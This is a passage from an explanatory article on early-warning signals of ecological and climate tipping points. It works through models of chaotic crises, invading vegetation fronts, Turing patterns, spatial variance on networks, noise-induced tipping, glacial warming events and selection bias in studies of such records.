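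Schreiber wrote that the population becomes more variable before it collapses under falling predation, but did not calculate variance or autocorrelation. Boettiger and colleagues later plotted both indicators for this model as predation rises, and found that variance fell and autocorrelation rose before the collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) cites the same model as an example of how variance can rise when no transition is near.

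These descriptions are compatible because the map has three thresholds. With r = 4.5 and sK = 16, the population persists when m is below about 4.5, dies out when m is between about 4.5 and 10.29, and can persist again up to about 20.3. A persisting population therefore dies out when predation rises past about 4.5 or 20.3, or when it falls below 10.29.

The collapse near m = 4.5 is the one that fits the account by Boettiger and colleagues, who describe a chaotic population that a small increase in predation drives extinct. Two changes in the map may explain why the indicators disagree there. The highest density falls from 7.4 without predators to 5.0 at m = 2 and 3.6 at m = 4, which tends to reduce the variance. A very sparse population also grows more slowly, multiplying by exp(4.5 − m) per generation, which is 12 at m = 2 but only 1.6 at m = 4. It therefore stays rare for longer after each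 crash, and the consecutive low counts make neighbouring values more alike. At m = 4.5 the deepest crash leaves about one ten-thousandth of the carrying capacity, and the map needs about 150 generations to recover. A real population that small would probably die out by chance. In the map, the Allee threshold appears at zero when m passes 4.5 and reaches the density left by the deepest crash at m ≈ 4.507.

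The threshold at 20.3 is an ordinary saddle-node, where the upper resting state merges with A. Above m ≈ 16.1 the population settles at that upper state, so the linear formulas apply.

| Predation m | Lag-1 autocorrelation, c | Variance (in units of θ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | −0.77 | 2.5 |
| 18 | −0.47 | 1.3 |
| 19 | −0.10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 20.3 | 0.87 | 4.0 |

Between m = 17 and m = 20, nine tenths of the way to the collapse, the variance halves while the autocorrelation climbs steadily. The variance falls because the population starts close to a period-doubling and first moves away from it. An analyst who treats falling variance as a sign of safety would therefore be reassured until very late. Autocorrelation is a better warning sign here, but it rises in the same way from m = 17 to m = 18, where there is no danger yet.

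Variance also rises along the same predation axis when no transition is nearby. As predation falls from 18 to 14, the steady population passes the period-doubling at 16.1 and starts to swing between high and low years. Its variance increases considerably, although the crisis is still far off, at 10.29.

### Falling variance without chaos

Variance can also fall before a collapse in continuous-time models. *Crossing the boundary* (Schreiber and Rudolf, 2007) describes models of consumers that move from one habitat to another as they mature. The productivity and danger of each habitat strongly affect where and when the animals are abundant. According to Boettiger and colleagues, in the version that Schreiber and Rudolf published in 2008, the variance decreases before a sudden transition to extinction, although the dynamics are not chaotic.

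This example shows that variance can be misleading even without chaos. It doesn't rule out that recovery slows down, since the slowing may be hidden in another life stage, as in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*.

Recovery can also speed up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call this critical speeding up and describe two ways it can arise. The first, from Pomeau and Le Berre, applies to stick-slip systems and has an experimental counterpart. In the second, an ecological mechanism from Titus and Watson, changing conditions narrow the basin of attraction instead of flattening its floor.

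A small equation shows how squeezing works:

dx/dt = −(x/b)(1 − x/b)

The attractor is 0, the edge of its basin is b, and the decay rate is k = 1/b. As b shrinks, the edge comes closer and the walls become steeper. With noise of strength s = 0.1 and a reading every 0.1 time units, the formulas give:

| Distance to the edge, b | Decay rate k | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Distance to the edge in standard deviations |
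|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.00025 | 0.14 | 3.2 |

Both indicators fall, as they would if the system were becoming safer. But the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the square root of b, so ordinary fluctuations can eventually reach the edge. The indicators measure the decay rate correctly, but fast recovery from small pushes does not imply protection against larger ones.

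### Hastings and Wysham's argument

The best-known case against general-purpose warnings is *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (2010), by the ecologists Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham. Hastings, Wysham and Goldwyn had taken a more balanced view in *Overview of the importance of studying transient dynamics in ecology and conservation* (2008), where they wrote that some sudden shifts in linked populations have precursors and others follow no obvious change.

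The 2010 argument starts from the idea of a potential, a landscape V in which the system always moves downhill:

dx/dt = −dV/dx

The marble's tray is such a landscape. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, V is approximately ky²/2, where y is the distance from the lowest point. The decay rate k is therefore the curvature of the valley floor, which flattens as the system approaches a saddle-node. Hastings and Wysham argued that the standard indicators depend on a smooth landscape of this kind, and that many ecological models do not have one.

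One of their examples is a continuous-time food chain of three species that live in six patches and all migrate between them. The carrying capacity varies at random, and the strength of this variation is the parameter that changes. When the variation is weak, the three species coexist on a chaotic attractor. Boettiger and colleagues report that a small increase drives the top predator extinct and the system shifts rapidly to a regular cycle. As the threshold approaches, neither the variance nor the skewness (the lopsidedness of the distribution) changes for any of the species, even though the environment is becoming more variable.

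The other example has eight patches joined by migration, each following a Ricker map. It continues the pair's earlier work on the same kind of model in *Sudden shifts in ecological systems* (2008). In lecture slides, Hastings (2019) attributes the long transients of such patches to crises and shows two populations that can switch from fluctuating together to fluctuating in opposition. An observer who recorded only the total would then see smaller fluctuations, because a high count in one patch would offset a low count in the other.

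### How much depends on chaos and how much on noise

The lack of a potential cannot be the whole explanation. Hastings and colleagues note in their 2026 review that ecosystems with many variables usually have no potential, although a quasi-potential, a similar landscape built by adding noise to the system, can often stand in for one. A system that only moves downhill on a potential cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation, because a cycle would have to return to its starting height. Yet recovery slows before every Hopf bifurcation, so slowing does not require a potential.

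Chaos is one of two features of the food chain example that keep the indicators from changing, and it explains the flat variance. Suppose that chaotic motion contributes 0.1 to the variance of a species and noise contributes 0.001. If the noise becomes 20% stronger, its contribution rises by 44%, but the total variance rises by only 0.4%. In a population at rest, without chaos, the total variance would rise by 44%, which an observer might well notice.

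There is no slowing because the changing condition is noise, and in the linear formulas stronger noise does not alter the rate at which disturbances to a resting state decay. It only makes a chance escape more likely, though the probability can rise steeply enough to resemble a threshold. For weak noise, the mean wait for an escape grows roughly as exp(B/s²), where s is the noise strength and B measures the height of the barrier. If B/s² is 20, a 20% increase in s reduces that ratio to 13.9 and shortens the wait by a factor of about 450. A simulation of fixed length could then show no escapes at the lower noise level and a prompt one at the higher level.

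The food chain therefore supports only the claim that variance and skewness can stay flat when stronger noise ends a chaotic regime, which is narrower than the title of the 2010 paper. Other statistics may still change, as in the PlaSim climate model in the previous section, where correlations decayed more slowly as a chaotic attractor neared its end. UC Davis' *climate systems can tip without warning ecologist says* presented the study next to a list of possible climate tipping points, such as the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, but models of patches and food chains provide little evidence about those.

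Later work has tested the effect of noise without any chaos. Remo, Fuhrmann and Jäger (2019), in *On the effect of forcing on fold bifurcations and early-warning signals*, studied a population with an Allee effect in continuous time:

dx/dt = (r/K²)·x(K − x)(x − S) − (β + κF)·x

S is the density below which growth fails, β is a constant stress such as harvesting, and κF is an additional stress that varies randomly between 0 and κ. Like the random carrying capacity in the food chain, this noise affects the population through its living conditions rather than directly. Because the noise is bounded, the model still has a definite threshold. Remo and colleagues note that unbounded noise would remove the sharp bifurcation.

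Without random stress, the model has an ordinary saddle-node and the recovery rate falls to zero. When random stress is added, the stable and unstable states move up and down with it and touch only when the stress has been near its maximum for a long time. Remo and colleagues call this a non-smooth fold, a term unrelated to the smoothness of a potential. They proved that, within a range of parameters, every fold in the randomly stressed model is of this kind, and that the long-run recovery rate stays away from zero up to the collapse.

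In their example, r is 80, K is 10 and S is 0.1. A random stress of up to κ = 6 lowers the critical value of β from about 20 to about 14. If the stress varies slowly compared with the population's recovery, the average recovery rate is about 20 per unit of time at the collapse, against about 70 when β is zero. Extending this decline to zero would not locate the threshold. When Remo and colleagues changed r and β together, even this partial warning disappeared because the recovery rate moved away from zero all the way to the collapse.

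So the form of the noise alone can remove the expected slowing. There is still little theory for such cases, and *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) calls the mathematics of populations with both an Allee effect and a random environment "woefully underdeveloped". Boettiger and Hastings, in a comment in *Nature*, urged researchers to stop searching for "generic" signals and to make predictions about particular systems from data they can readily collect.

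For the stressed population, such data might still contain a signal. During a long spell of high stress, the two states come close together and recovery slows temporarily. Remo and colleagues therefore also looked at recovery rates over limited periods, and found that near a non-smooth fold these rates vary widely instead of clustering around the long-run average. Whether an observer sees the slow periods depends on how long each measurement period is and how many of them the record contains.

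## Spatial systems: invading fronts and pattern-forming instabilities

The populations in the previous section had a single density at any moment, except in the patch models of Hastings and Wysham. A real landscape can be forest on one side of a valley and savanna on the other, and the boundary between them can move. If the boundary moves into the forest, the whole forest can disappear, even though every part of it would still recover quickly from a small disturbance.

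### A front between two stable states

The standard model of such a boundary is

u_t = D·u_xx + u(1 − u)(u − a)

where u is the plant cover at each place, as a fraction of its maximum, and u_t is its rate of change. The term D·u_xx describes spreading. It adds cover where a place has less than its neighbours on average, and removes cover where it has more. Without this term, each place has two stable states, bare (0) and fully covered (1), and a is the threshold between them. Worsening conditions raise a.

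If the whole landscape is covered, a small uniform loss of cover decays at the local rate k = 1 − a. This rate reaches zero only at a = 1, the tipping point of any single place, where the threshold meets the covered state.

Now suppose that the left half of the landscape is covered and the right half is bare. A front joins them and moves to the right at speed c without changing shape. To find c, try a front whose slope at each level of cover is −g·u(1 − u), with g an unknown constant. Every term in the equation then contains the factor u(1 − u), and dividing by it leaves

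c·g = D·g²(1 − 2u) + u − a.

This must hold at every level of cover, so the terms containing u must cancel, which gives g = 1/√(2D). The remaining terms give

c = √(D/2)·(1 − 2a).

Plants advance when a is below 1/2, and bare ground advances when a is above it. The front stands still at a = 1/2, the Maxwell point. The table uses D = 1 and a reading every 0.5 time units.

| Threshold a | Front speed c | Local decay rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation of a uniform disturbance |
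|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing special happens to the decay rate or the autocorrelation at a = 1/2. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (2015) concludes that any warning based on slow recovery will miss the crossing of the Maxwell point, because both states are stable there.

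The indicators can still change before the Maxwell point, however. Many vegetation models use the equation db/dt = −αb + βb² − γb³ for the biomass b at one place, with α as the stress. *Stochastic Desertification* (2014) gives β²/(4γ) as the tipping point and 2β²/(9γ) as the Maxwell point, which is eight ninths of the tipping-point stress. As the stress rises from zero to the Maxwell point, the decay rate falls by 78%, from β²/γ to 2β²/(9γ), and the variance rises by a factor of 4.5. An analyst would see a clear warning in this case, but would be wrong to assume that the vegetation is safe until the tipping point.

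The gap between the two points varies widely from model to model. Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems*, calculated Maxwell points for two models. In a dryland model, bare ground starts to advance when rainfall drops to about 6.35 in the model's units, and uniform vegetation collapses at about 5.79. In a model of humid savanna and forest, both states are stable while the growth rate of forest trees is between 0.03 and 0.8. The Maxwell point is at 0.449, so as the growth rate declines, savanna starts to spread into the forest long before the forest would collapse as a whole.

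### The patch that starts the invasion

A fully covered landscape has no front, so passing the Maxwell point changes nothing until a fire, a drought or clearing creates a bare patch. The patch must also be large enough, because plants reseed a small one from all sides. In two dimensions, the curved edge of a round patch with radius R adds an inward speed of about D/R, provided that R is much larger than the width of the front. The patch therefore grows only if

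R > D/|c|.

With D = 1, the critical radius is about 7 at a = 0.6 and about 71 at a = 0.51, so just past the Maxwell point only a very large disturbance can start an invasion.

Random births and deaths can also create the bare patch. In *Stochastic Desertification*, plants sooner or later die out locally by chance, and beyond the Maxwell point the resulting holes can spread. Models without noise therefore wrongly predict that vegetation survives throughout the range between the Maxwell point and the tipping point. *Front propagation and effect of memory in stochastic desertification models* (2017) finds that the same kind of noise can cause extinction even before the Maxwell point, in a range where the noise-free model predicts that plants invade the desert. The transition is then continuous rather than sudden, as it is in the noise-free model.

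### When the shift is gradual

Boettiger and colleagues count this case among the rapid shifts, citing Bel, Hagberg and Meron (2012), who instead call the shift gradual and contrast it with the abrupt collapse of a whole landscape at its tipping point.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on the scale of observation. If a = 0.6 and a strip of land 1,000 units long has one bare patch in the middle, the two fronts take about 3,500 time units to reach the ends, or 1,400 times the local recovery time. A single plot in their path goes from 90% cover to 10% in about 44 time units. Somebody monitoring that plot sees a stable state with steady indicators and then a fairly sudden loss, while somebody with yearly maps of the strip sees a slow retreat. If a drought opens a bare patch every 20 units along the strip, the fronts meet after about 70 time units, and the change looks fast on the maps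 as well.

Bel, Hagberg and Meron therefore suggest tracking the average cover and the share of land that is still vegetated. These fall only once the shift has started, but if the fronts are slow, there may be time to stop them. Combining signals can also help, because spatial correlations can grow both before an abrupt collapse and during a gradual recovery, but average cover rises only during the recovery.

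Many dry landscapes have a regular pattern of vegetation and bare soil. In the model of Bel, Hagberg and Meron, a front between bare ground and a patterned state stands still over a range of conditions around the Maxwell point, rather than only at that point. A bare patch keeps its size within this range. If a drought pushes conditions beyond it, the patch expands over the nearest vegetation spots and stops when the rain returns. A series of droughts can thus remove the vegetation step by step, with long pauses without visible change.

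In *Gradual Regime Shifts in Fairy Circles*, Zelnik, Meron and Bel (2017) combined a model with field data to look for such steps in Namibian grassland dotted with round bare gaps called fairy circles. Each appearance or disappearance of a circle is a small local shift, and a long series of them can gradually change the whole landscape. Hastings and colleagues cite a similar shift in the western Baltic Sea, which spread from the open water towards the mainland and left small prey fish dominant in place of large predators.

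### A uniform state that breaks into patterns

Regular vegetation patterns can arise without an initial bare patch. Plants help rain soak into the soil, promoting growth nearby, but they also draw water from further away, hindering growth there. If water moves much faster than plants spread, a slightly denser spot gets denser and its surroundings get thinner. A uniform cover can then become unstable to disturbances of a particular wavelength while remaining stable to uniform ones. This is a Turing instability, and the parameter value at which it begins is a Turing bifurcation.

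The front model above cannot have one. In that model a wave of length L dies away at the rate k + D(2π/L)², so short waves always fade faster than a uniform disturbance. A model with both water and plants can behave differently. Sanders and Bastiaansen (2025), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, used one with these equations for water u and vegetation v:

u_t = p − u − uv² + u_xx

v_t = uv²(1 − hv) − mv + δ·v_xx

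Here p is rainfall, m is plant mortality, h limits growth at high density, and δ is the rate at which plants spread relative to water. With m = 0.5, h = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, linearising the equations around the uniform vegetated state gives the following decay rates.

| Rainfall p | Decay rate of a uniform disturbance | Decay rate of the slowest wave | Length of that wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
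| 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 1.634 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.6 |

When rainfall p falls to 1.634, the uniform vegetation breaks into patterns. Fluctuations at a single place are a mixture of waves of all lengths, and one group of these waves fades more and more slowly as rainfall approaches this value. The variance and autocorrelation of a local record therefore rise just as they do before a collapse, even though the plants need not collapse. Without spatial effects, the uniform vegetation would last until rainfall fell to 1.105, and the patterns may survive at even lower rainfall.

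The average over the whole landscape, by contrast, reflects only the uniform disturbance, because waves cancel out in it. At the Turing bifurcation, this disturbance still decays at half its earlier rate, whereas its decay rate falls to zero as a saddle-node of the uniform state approaches. Comparing a local record with the landscape average could therefore help distinguish the two bifurcations, although local noise also cancels out over a large area and leaves little variation in the average to measure.

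### Estimating which wave is losing stability

Sanders and Bastiaansen turn this difference into a test that uses a series of maps made before the transition. The analyst subtracts from each map its spatial average, which is taken as the current equilibrium, then divides the series into time windows. In each window, a least-squares fit finds the linear equation that best relates the rate of change at each place to the local deviations and their curvature in space. The fitted equation gives the decay rate of every wavelength. If the slowest-decaying disturbance is uniform, the system is heading for a tipping point such as a saddle-node, and if it has a finite wavelength, the system is heading for pattern formation.

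They tested the method on simulations of their dryland model, with 100 runs for each setting. With δ = 0.5, uniform vegetation collapses at a saddle-node, and with δ = 0.01 it breaks into patterns. For moderate noise that varied over short distances, the method usually identified the right kind of disturbance, and more reliably closer to the bifurcation. It also worked when rainfall decreased steadily from 20 to 2 during the run.

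The method failed in two main cases. When the noise was ten times stronger than in the standard setting, the estimates were wrong, probably because the noise pushed some places out of the basin of the vegetated state, where a linear equation no longer applies. The method also did poorly when all long waves faded at nearly the same rate, as they did with δ = 0.1. There, patterns appear at a rainfall of 1.114 and the saddle-node lies at 1.105, so mistaking one transition for the other matters less for forecasting the timing, but the two outcomes may still differ greatly.

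The method needs a lot of data. Longer observation helped most, while using only a quarter of the time steps made little difference. But the standard run had 10,000 time steps at 400 places within about one recovery time, so a quarter is still 2,500 maps. The maps must also be fine enough to resolve the distance over which the noise is correlated. The simulations supplied both water and vegetation data, and the fitted equation had the same form as the one that produced them. An ecologist with satellite images of vegetation would have no water data and would not know the correct form of the equation.

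Sanders and Bastiaansen acknowledge that the method also does not predict what happens after the uniform state loses stability. It could not locate a Maxwell point either, because all small disturbances still fade there.

### Do patterns prevent a collapse?

Banerjee and colleagues argue that vegetation patterns can prevent a collapse. In their dryland model, patterns appear at a higher rainfall than the tipping point of uniform vegetation and persist slightly below that point. Patterns with several different spacings may be stable at the same rainfall. As rainfall falls, the vegetation can move from one spacing to another in a series of small losses instead of one large one. Mathematicians call the set of stable combinations of rainfall and spacing a Busse balloon. Its shape differs between models, so Banerjee and colleagues advise checking case by case whether patterns prevent a collapse.

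Their model of savanna and forest has no Turing instability. Savanna grasses fuel fires that kill forest trees, and forest trees shade out the grasses. When two kinds of vegetation only suppress each other, neither can form the self-reinforcing patches that a Turing pattern needs. In 3,000 simulations that started with a savanna patch inside a forest, no stable mixture appeared.

The outcome changed when the growth rate of forest trees varied by about 5% from place to place, between 0.435 and 0.485, because it was then above the Maxwell point of 0.449 in some places and below it in others. The fronts stopped where the growth rate crossed the Maxwell point, so patches of forest and savanna persisted side by side.

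A Turing instability can also trigger a collapse. In *Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions*, van der Voort, Baudena and colleagues (2025) modelled trees and grass in dry savannas. Grass competes with young trees for water, while mature trees help grass grow by shading it. In the non-spatial model, slowing tree growth turns the savanna into treeless grassland at a saddle-node. With spatial effects, patterns sometimes keep trees alive beyond that point. In other cases, a growing pattern never settles and the savanna collapses into grassland, which the non-spatial model does not predict.

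The distinction is similar to that between the two forms of the Hopf bifurcation. Small patterns grow smoothly and then stabilise at a supercritical Turing bifurcation, but at a subcritical one they keep growing until the system reaches large patterns or another state. As with the Hopf bifurcation, the linear decay rates are the same in both forms, so neither variance nor the test of Sanders and Bastiaansen can distinguish them. Van der Voort and colleagues argue that the temporary patterns could serve as a warning, but an observer would still have to find out whether they are settling or growing, and may have little time to do so.

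Pinto-Ramos and Martinez-Garcia (2025), in *How spatial patterns can lead to less resilient ecosystems*, question two assumptions behind the view that patterns protect ecosystems: that the landscape is endless and that all directions are alike. They modelled a strip of vegetation between two deserts, with each plant affecting its neighbours more strongly on one side than on the other, as happens on a slope or where wind carries fog. Without this asymmetry, patterned vegetation survived more stress than uniform vegetation. The asymmetry reduced the stress both could survive, because the desert edge began to advance while the interior was still stable. The reduction was faster for patterned vegetation, which collapsed at lower stress than uniform vegetation once the asymmetry was strong enough.

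This collapse also starts at the edge, so recovery tests in the interior would give no warning. Pinto-Ramos and Martinez-Garcia say a single image may not reveal the directional effect either, and recommend repeated images or measurements on the ground. They found the same behaviour in two different kinds of vegetation model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one equation. But they also point out that no field evidence directly links patterns to greater resilience, and their own evidence for the opposite comes entirely from models. For now, a pattern seen from the air is poor evidence that vegetation is either safe or at risk.

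### Indicators from a single snapshot

An observer can also look for slowing by recording many places once and calculating the variance between them. This spatial variance does not require a long record of any one place, but it is harder to interpret when the places differed to begin with.

Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, analysed it for networks, in which many units, or nodes, influence the nodes they are linked to. A node could be a lake, a species or a town. The expected spatial variance is exactly the sum of two parts,

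S + Φ,

where S is the variance between the nodes' equilibrium states and Φ comes from random fluctuations. Only Φ can grow without limit near a bifurcation. If S falls from 0.50 to 0.30 as conditions change while Φ rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the total falls from 0.51 to 0.40, and the warning is lost.

For N nodes near the bifurcation, the growing part is approximately

Φ ≈ σ²(1 − ρ)/(2k(N − 1)),

where k is the decay rate of the weakening pattern and σ is the strength with which noise drives that pattern. The number ρ measures how evenly the pattern moves the nodes. If it moves them all by the same amount, ρ is 1 and the growing part vanishes, because a shift common to all nodes does not change the variance between them.

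Masuda also examined other snapshot statistics. Skewness, kurtosis (which reflects how common extreme values are) and Moran's I (which measures how alike linked nodes are) all approach fixed values that depend on the network. There is no general rule for whether a rise or a fall in them is the warning. Close to the bifurcation, the skewness is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, propose a simple remedy for the effect of S. They record each node's average state far from the transition, subtract it from later readings, and calculate the variance of the differences. They tested this on 40 networks with four models, covering interacting species, epidemics, gene regulation and coupled units with two stable states each, and varied the conditions in different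 ways to produce ten scenarios.

When the links between nodes weakened, the ordinary spatial variance steepened before the transition in at most 20% of the networks. The corrected variance did so in at least 85% of the networks in eight of the ten scenarios, and in at least 60% in the other two. It also outperformed the variance of a single node calculated from up to 200 readings. Measuring about a fifth of the nodes was enough, and choosing them at random worked about as well as any other rule.

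These results come from simulations of fixed networks with two-way links, and Bandara and colleagues leave tests on real data for later. An observer also needs a baseline from when the system was far from the transition, which may not exist if monitoring of an ecosystem began only after it declined. Masuda's theory assumes that a decay rate falls to zero, so it gives no reason to expect a signal at a Maxwell point or a crisis.

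False alarms may be the larger problem. Every scenario in the test ended in a transition, so the test did not measure how often the corrected variance would steepen without one. If nodes respond in proportion to changing conditions, some more strongly than others, their differences from the baseline grow in proportion to the change. The variance of those differences grows with the square of the change, so it steepens even though no node is any closer to a tipping point.

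## Shifts that look the same: unmeasured variables, noise, fast change and long transients

Variance and autocorrelation can stay steady before a sudden shift even when neither a crisis nor an invading front caused it. An ordinary saddle-node bifurcation can leave this record if nobody measures the variable that slows down. So can a chance push out of an unchanged basin, a change in conditions too fast for the system to follow, or a threshold that the system passed long ago.

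### A saddle-node that shows only in the juveniles

The main model in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, by Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), is small enough to show exactly how slowing can stay out of sight. Predators eat adult prey but leave the juveniles alone. With J juveniles, A adults and P predators, the equations are

dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − 0.1A − AP

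dP/dt = AP − μP

where μ is the predators' death rate and J/(1 + J²) is the number of juveniles that mature per unit of time. As μ rises, the predators collapse at a saddle-node at μ ≈ 0.553.

Boerlijst and colleagues raised μ from 0.4 in small steps, made small random changes to the death rates, and computed the indicators from 50,000 time units at each step. The juveniles showed the warning mentioned in the first section only when their own death rate varied, either alone or independently of the other two. When only the adults' death rate varied, or all three rose and fell together as they might in good and bad years, no group showed a warning, and the autocorrelation of all three groups even fell.

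Linearising the equations shows why. At the saddle-node, the system stops recovering from a disturbance that changes the juveniles, changes the predators about a tenth as much in the opposite direction, and leaves the adults unchanged. The other motion is an oscillation, mainly between adults and predators, that dies away faster as the collapse approaches.

| Predator death rate μ | Decay rate of the pattern that leads to collapse | Decay rate of the oscillation |
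|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.553 | 0 | 0.45 |

At μ = 0.50 the oscillation is still the slowest motion in the system, so an analyst who tracked the slowest recovery would see it speed up. Counts of adults or predators mostly follow this oscillation until the collapse.

The same calculation shows which disturbances affect the weakening pattern. Near the saddle-node, a small rise ε in the juveniles' death rate pushes this pattern down by 1.12ε. The same rise in the predators' death rate pushes it up by ε, because fewer predators leave more adults to reproduce. A change in the adults' death rate does not push it. If all three rates rise by ε together, the net push is only 0.12ε downward. Noise shared equally by all three rates therefore gives the pattern only about 1% of the variance that the juveniles' noise alone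 would.

Boerlijst and colleagues found the same lack of early-warning signals at the model's other saddle-node, and in a more detailed model that tracks each consumer's body size. They say that three collapses without warning signals in published models suggest the problem is not extremely rare, but they leave open how common it is in nature.

### How extra variables mute or strengthen the signal

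The more variables a system has, the more motions there are to obscure the one that is slowing down. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated how this affects a forecast. In the saddle-node example from the first section, the variance of the slowing motion is 0.0001/√m, and an unrelated fluctuation adds a constant 0.001. If an analyst raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its value at m = 1, the alarm comes at m = 0.44 without the extra fluctuation, but only at m = 0.024 with it.

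The error is just as serious if the analyst uses the variance to estimate the distance to the threshold. For the weakening motion alone, the remaining distance is proportional to the inverse square of the variance. At m = 0.01 the recorded variance has not quite doubled, so the analyst would estimate that 30% of the distance is left, when the true figure is 1%.

Inertia can strengthen the signal. If the marble in the tray were heavy enough to keep rolling after a push, the autocorrelation of its position would be higher than without inertia and would rise faster near the threshold. But with very strong friction, the autocorrelation starts so close to 1 that it has little room to rise. The marble's speed gives no warning in either case, because its variance depends on the noise and the friction but not on the distance to the threshold.

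The indicators also need something to disturb the system. Bar, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied magnetic materials in which thermal fluctuations are too weak to flip the magnetisation in *Disorder-aided Early Warning Signals*. Such a material can reach a saddle-node bifurcation with no warning in its noise. In simulations and in a cobalt film, they found signals in the response to a changing external field, which flips the magnetisation in a series of avalanches. In the simulations, the signals began earlier in more disordered materials.

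### A threshold that another system pushes

A system can be stable, with nothing weakening in it, until a neighbouring system shifts. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulated a slow upstream system that drives a downstream system 20 times faster. Both follow the equation

du/dt = 3u − u³ + forcing

and leave their lower state at a saddle-node when the forcing reaches 2. The upstream state drifts from about −1.7 to −1 and then jumps to 2 or more. In one version of the model, the downstream system feels a push only while the upstream state is between 0 and 1, which happens during the jump.

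Until then, the downstream system has a decay rate of 6 in its own time units, however close the upstream system is to its threshold. The team varied the strength of the push so that roughly half of the downstream systems tipped, then tested whether the trend in the estimated decay rate predicted which ones. Before the upstream jump began, the forecasts were no better than guessing. When the push was proportional to the upstream state at all times, the forecasts had some skill, though less than forecasts of the upstream jump itself.

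Ashwin and colleagues suggest that Greenland's melting ice could affect the Atlantic overturning circulation in this way, because the flow of fresh water into the ocean peaks while the ice sheet is collapsing. Warning signs in the circulation might then appear only after the ice sheet had begun to tip.

A gradual change in an upstream system can push a downstream system past its threshold without the upstream system itself tipping. Hastings and colleagues call this indirect tipping. Critical slowing down then occurs in the downstream system, so monitoring the upstream system alone cannot reveal it.

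### Chance escape from an unchanged basin

Noise can carry a system out of its basin even when conditions are constant, an event called noise-induced tipping. A standard model is

dx/dt = x − x³ + q + noise

where q stands for outside conditions. With q = 0, the attractors are −1 and 1, the edge between their basins is 0, and the local decay rate k is 2 at both attractors. The usual weak-noise formula gives the following average waits before a system at one attractor crosses to the other.

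| Noise strength s | Standard deviation around the attractor | Distance to the edge in standard deviations | Average wait (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 1,150 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 8 | 13,200 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.2 million |

At s = 0.3, the average wait is 2,300 times the recovery time of 0.5, but the crossing takes only a few time units. To an observer, this looks like a long stable period followed by a sudden collapse.

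Since nothing changes during the wait, the indicators should not change either. The chance of a crossing in the next time unit also stays the same, as it does for a system that has survived a crisis. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), by Boettiger and Hastings, accepts that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

One difference from a saddle-node bifurcation appears only after the shift. The old attractor still exists, so the system may return to it by chance even if conditions don't improve.

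### Two readings of the glacial warmings

The best-known candidates for noise-induced tipping are the Dansgaard–Oeschger events of the last ice age. During these events, the North Atlantic region warmed by 5 to 10 °C within a few decades, then cooled gradually over hundreds to thousands of years. Oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice record the changes.

Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen tested 25 of these warmings in 2010. Boettiger and colleagues report that the pair found no evidence of slowing in high-resolution ice-core data and concluded that random variability within the climate had caused the events.

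Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, reached a different conclusion using an ice core with one reading every 2.7 years on average. They argued that a single event is too noisy to judge and that theory predicts only the average behaviour of many events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen had considered the events as a group but had not averaged them. Cimatoribus and colleagues averaged the variance, the autocorrelation and a related measure of memory over the periods before events 2 to 16, and found a weak warning signal.

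They then compared this signal with simulations of several proposed mechanisms. Noise-induced tipping with constant q, a climate that oscillates by itself, and a cycle that passes close to a saddle all gave no warning. A warning did appear when a slow change in q carried the system past a saddle-node. It also appeared in stochastic resonance, in which q rises and falls regularly without reaching the threshold and noise triggers the transition.

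Stochastic resonance can explain why the signal is weak. In the simulation, q varies between −0.1 and 0.1, while the saddle-node lies at 0.385. For a system in the lower state, k falls from 2.3 to 1.7 as q rises through this range, and the variance grows by only about a third. But the chance of escape grows roughly twentyfold, because it depends exponentially on the height of the barrier. Most jumps therefore happen when q is favourable, although the indicators have hardly changed, and some happen at other times without any warning.

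The two studies differ more in what they infer from a faint average signal than in their data. Cimatoribus and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes simple, uncorrelated noise, which may not be realistic for the climate, and that other models could produce the same statistics. Their result makes constant conditions less likely but does not establish that the climate crossed a bifurcation.

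### Records selected because they jumped

Even noise-induced tipping can produce an apparent early-warning signal if researchers study only the records that ended in a jump. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this with a 1968 Californian court case. An expert had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts took this as proof that a defendant who matched was guilty, although a large city might contain several people who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction.

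A made-up example shows how the same confusion affects warning signals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stable systems jump by chance, 50 of those show a rising trend beforehand, and 495 of the other 9,900 also show one. A study of only the 100 jumps would find a trend in half of them, but of the 545 systems with a trend, 50 jumped, or about 9%.

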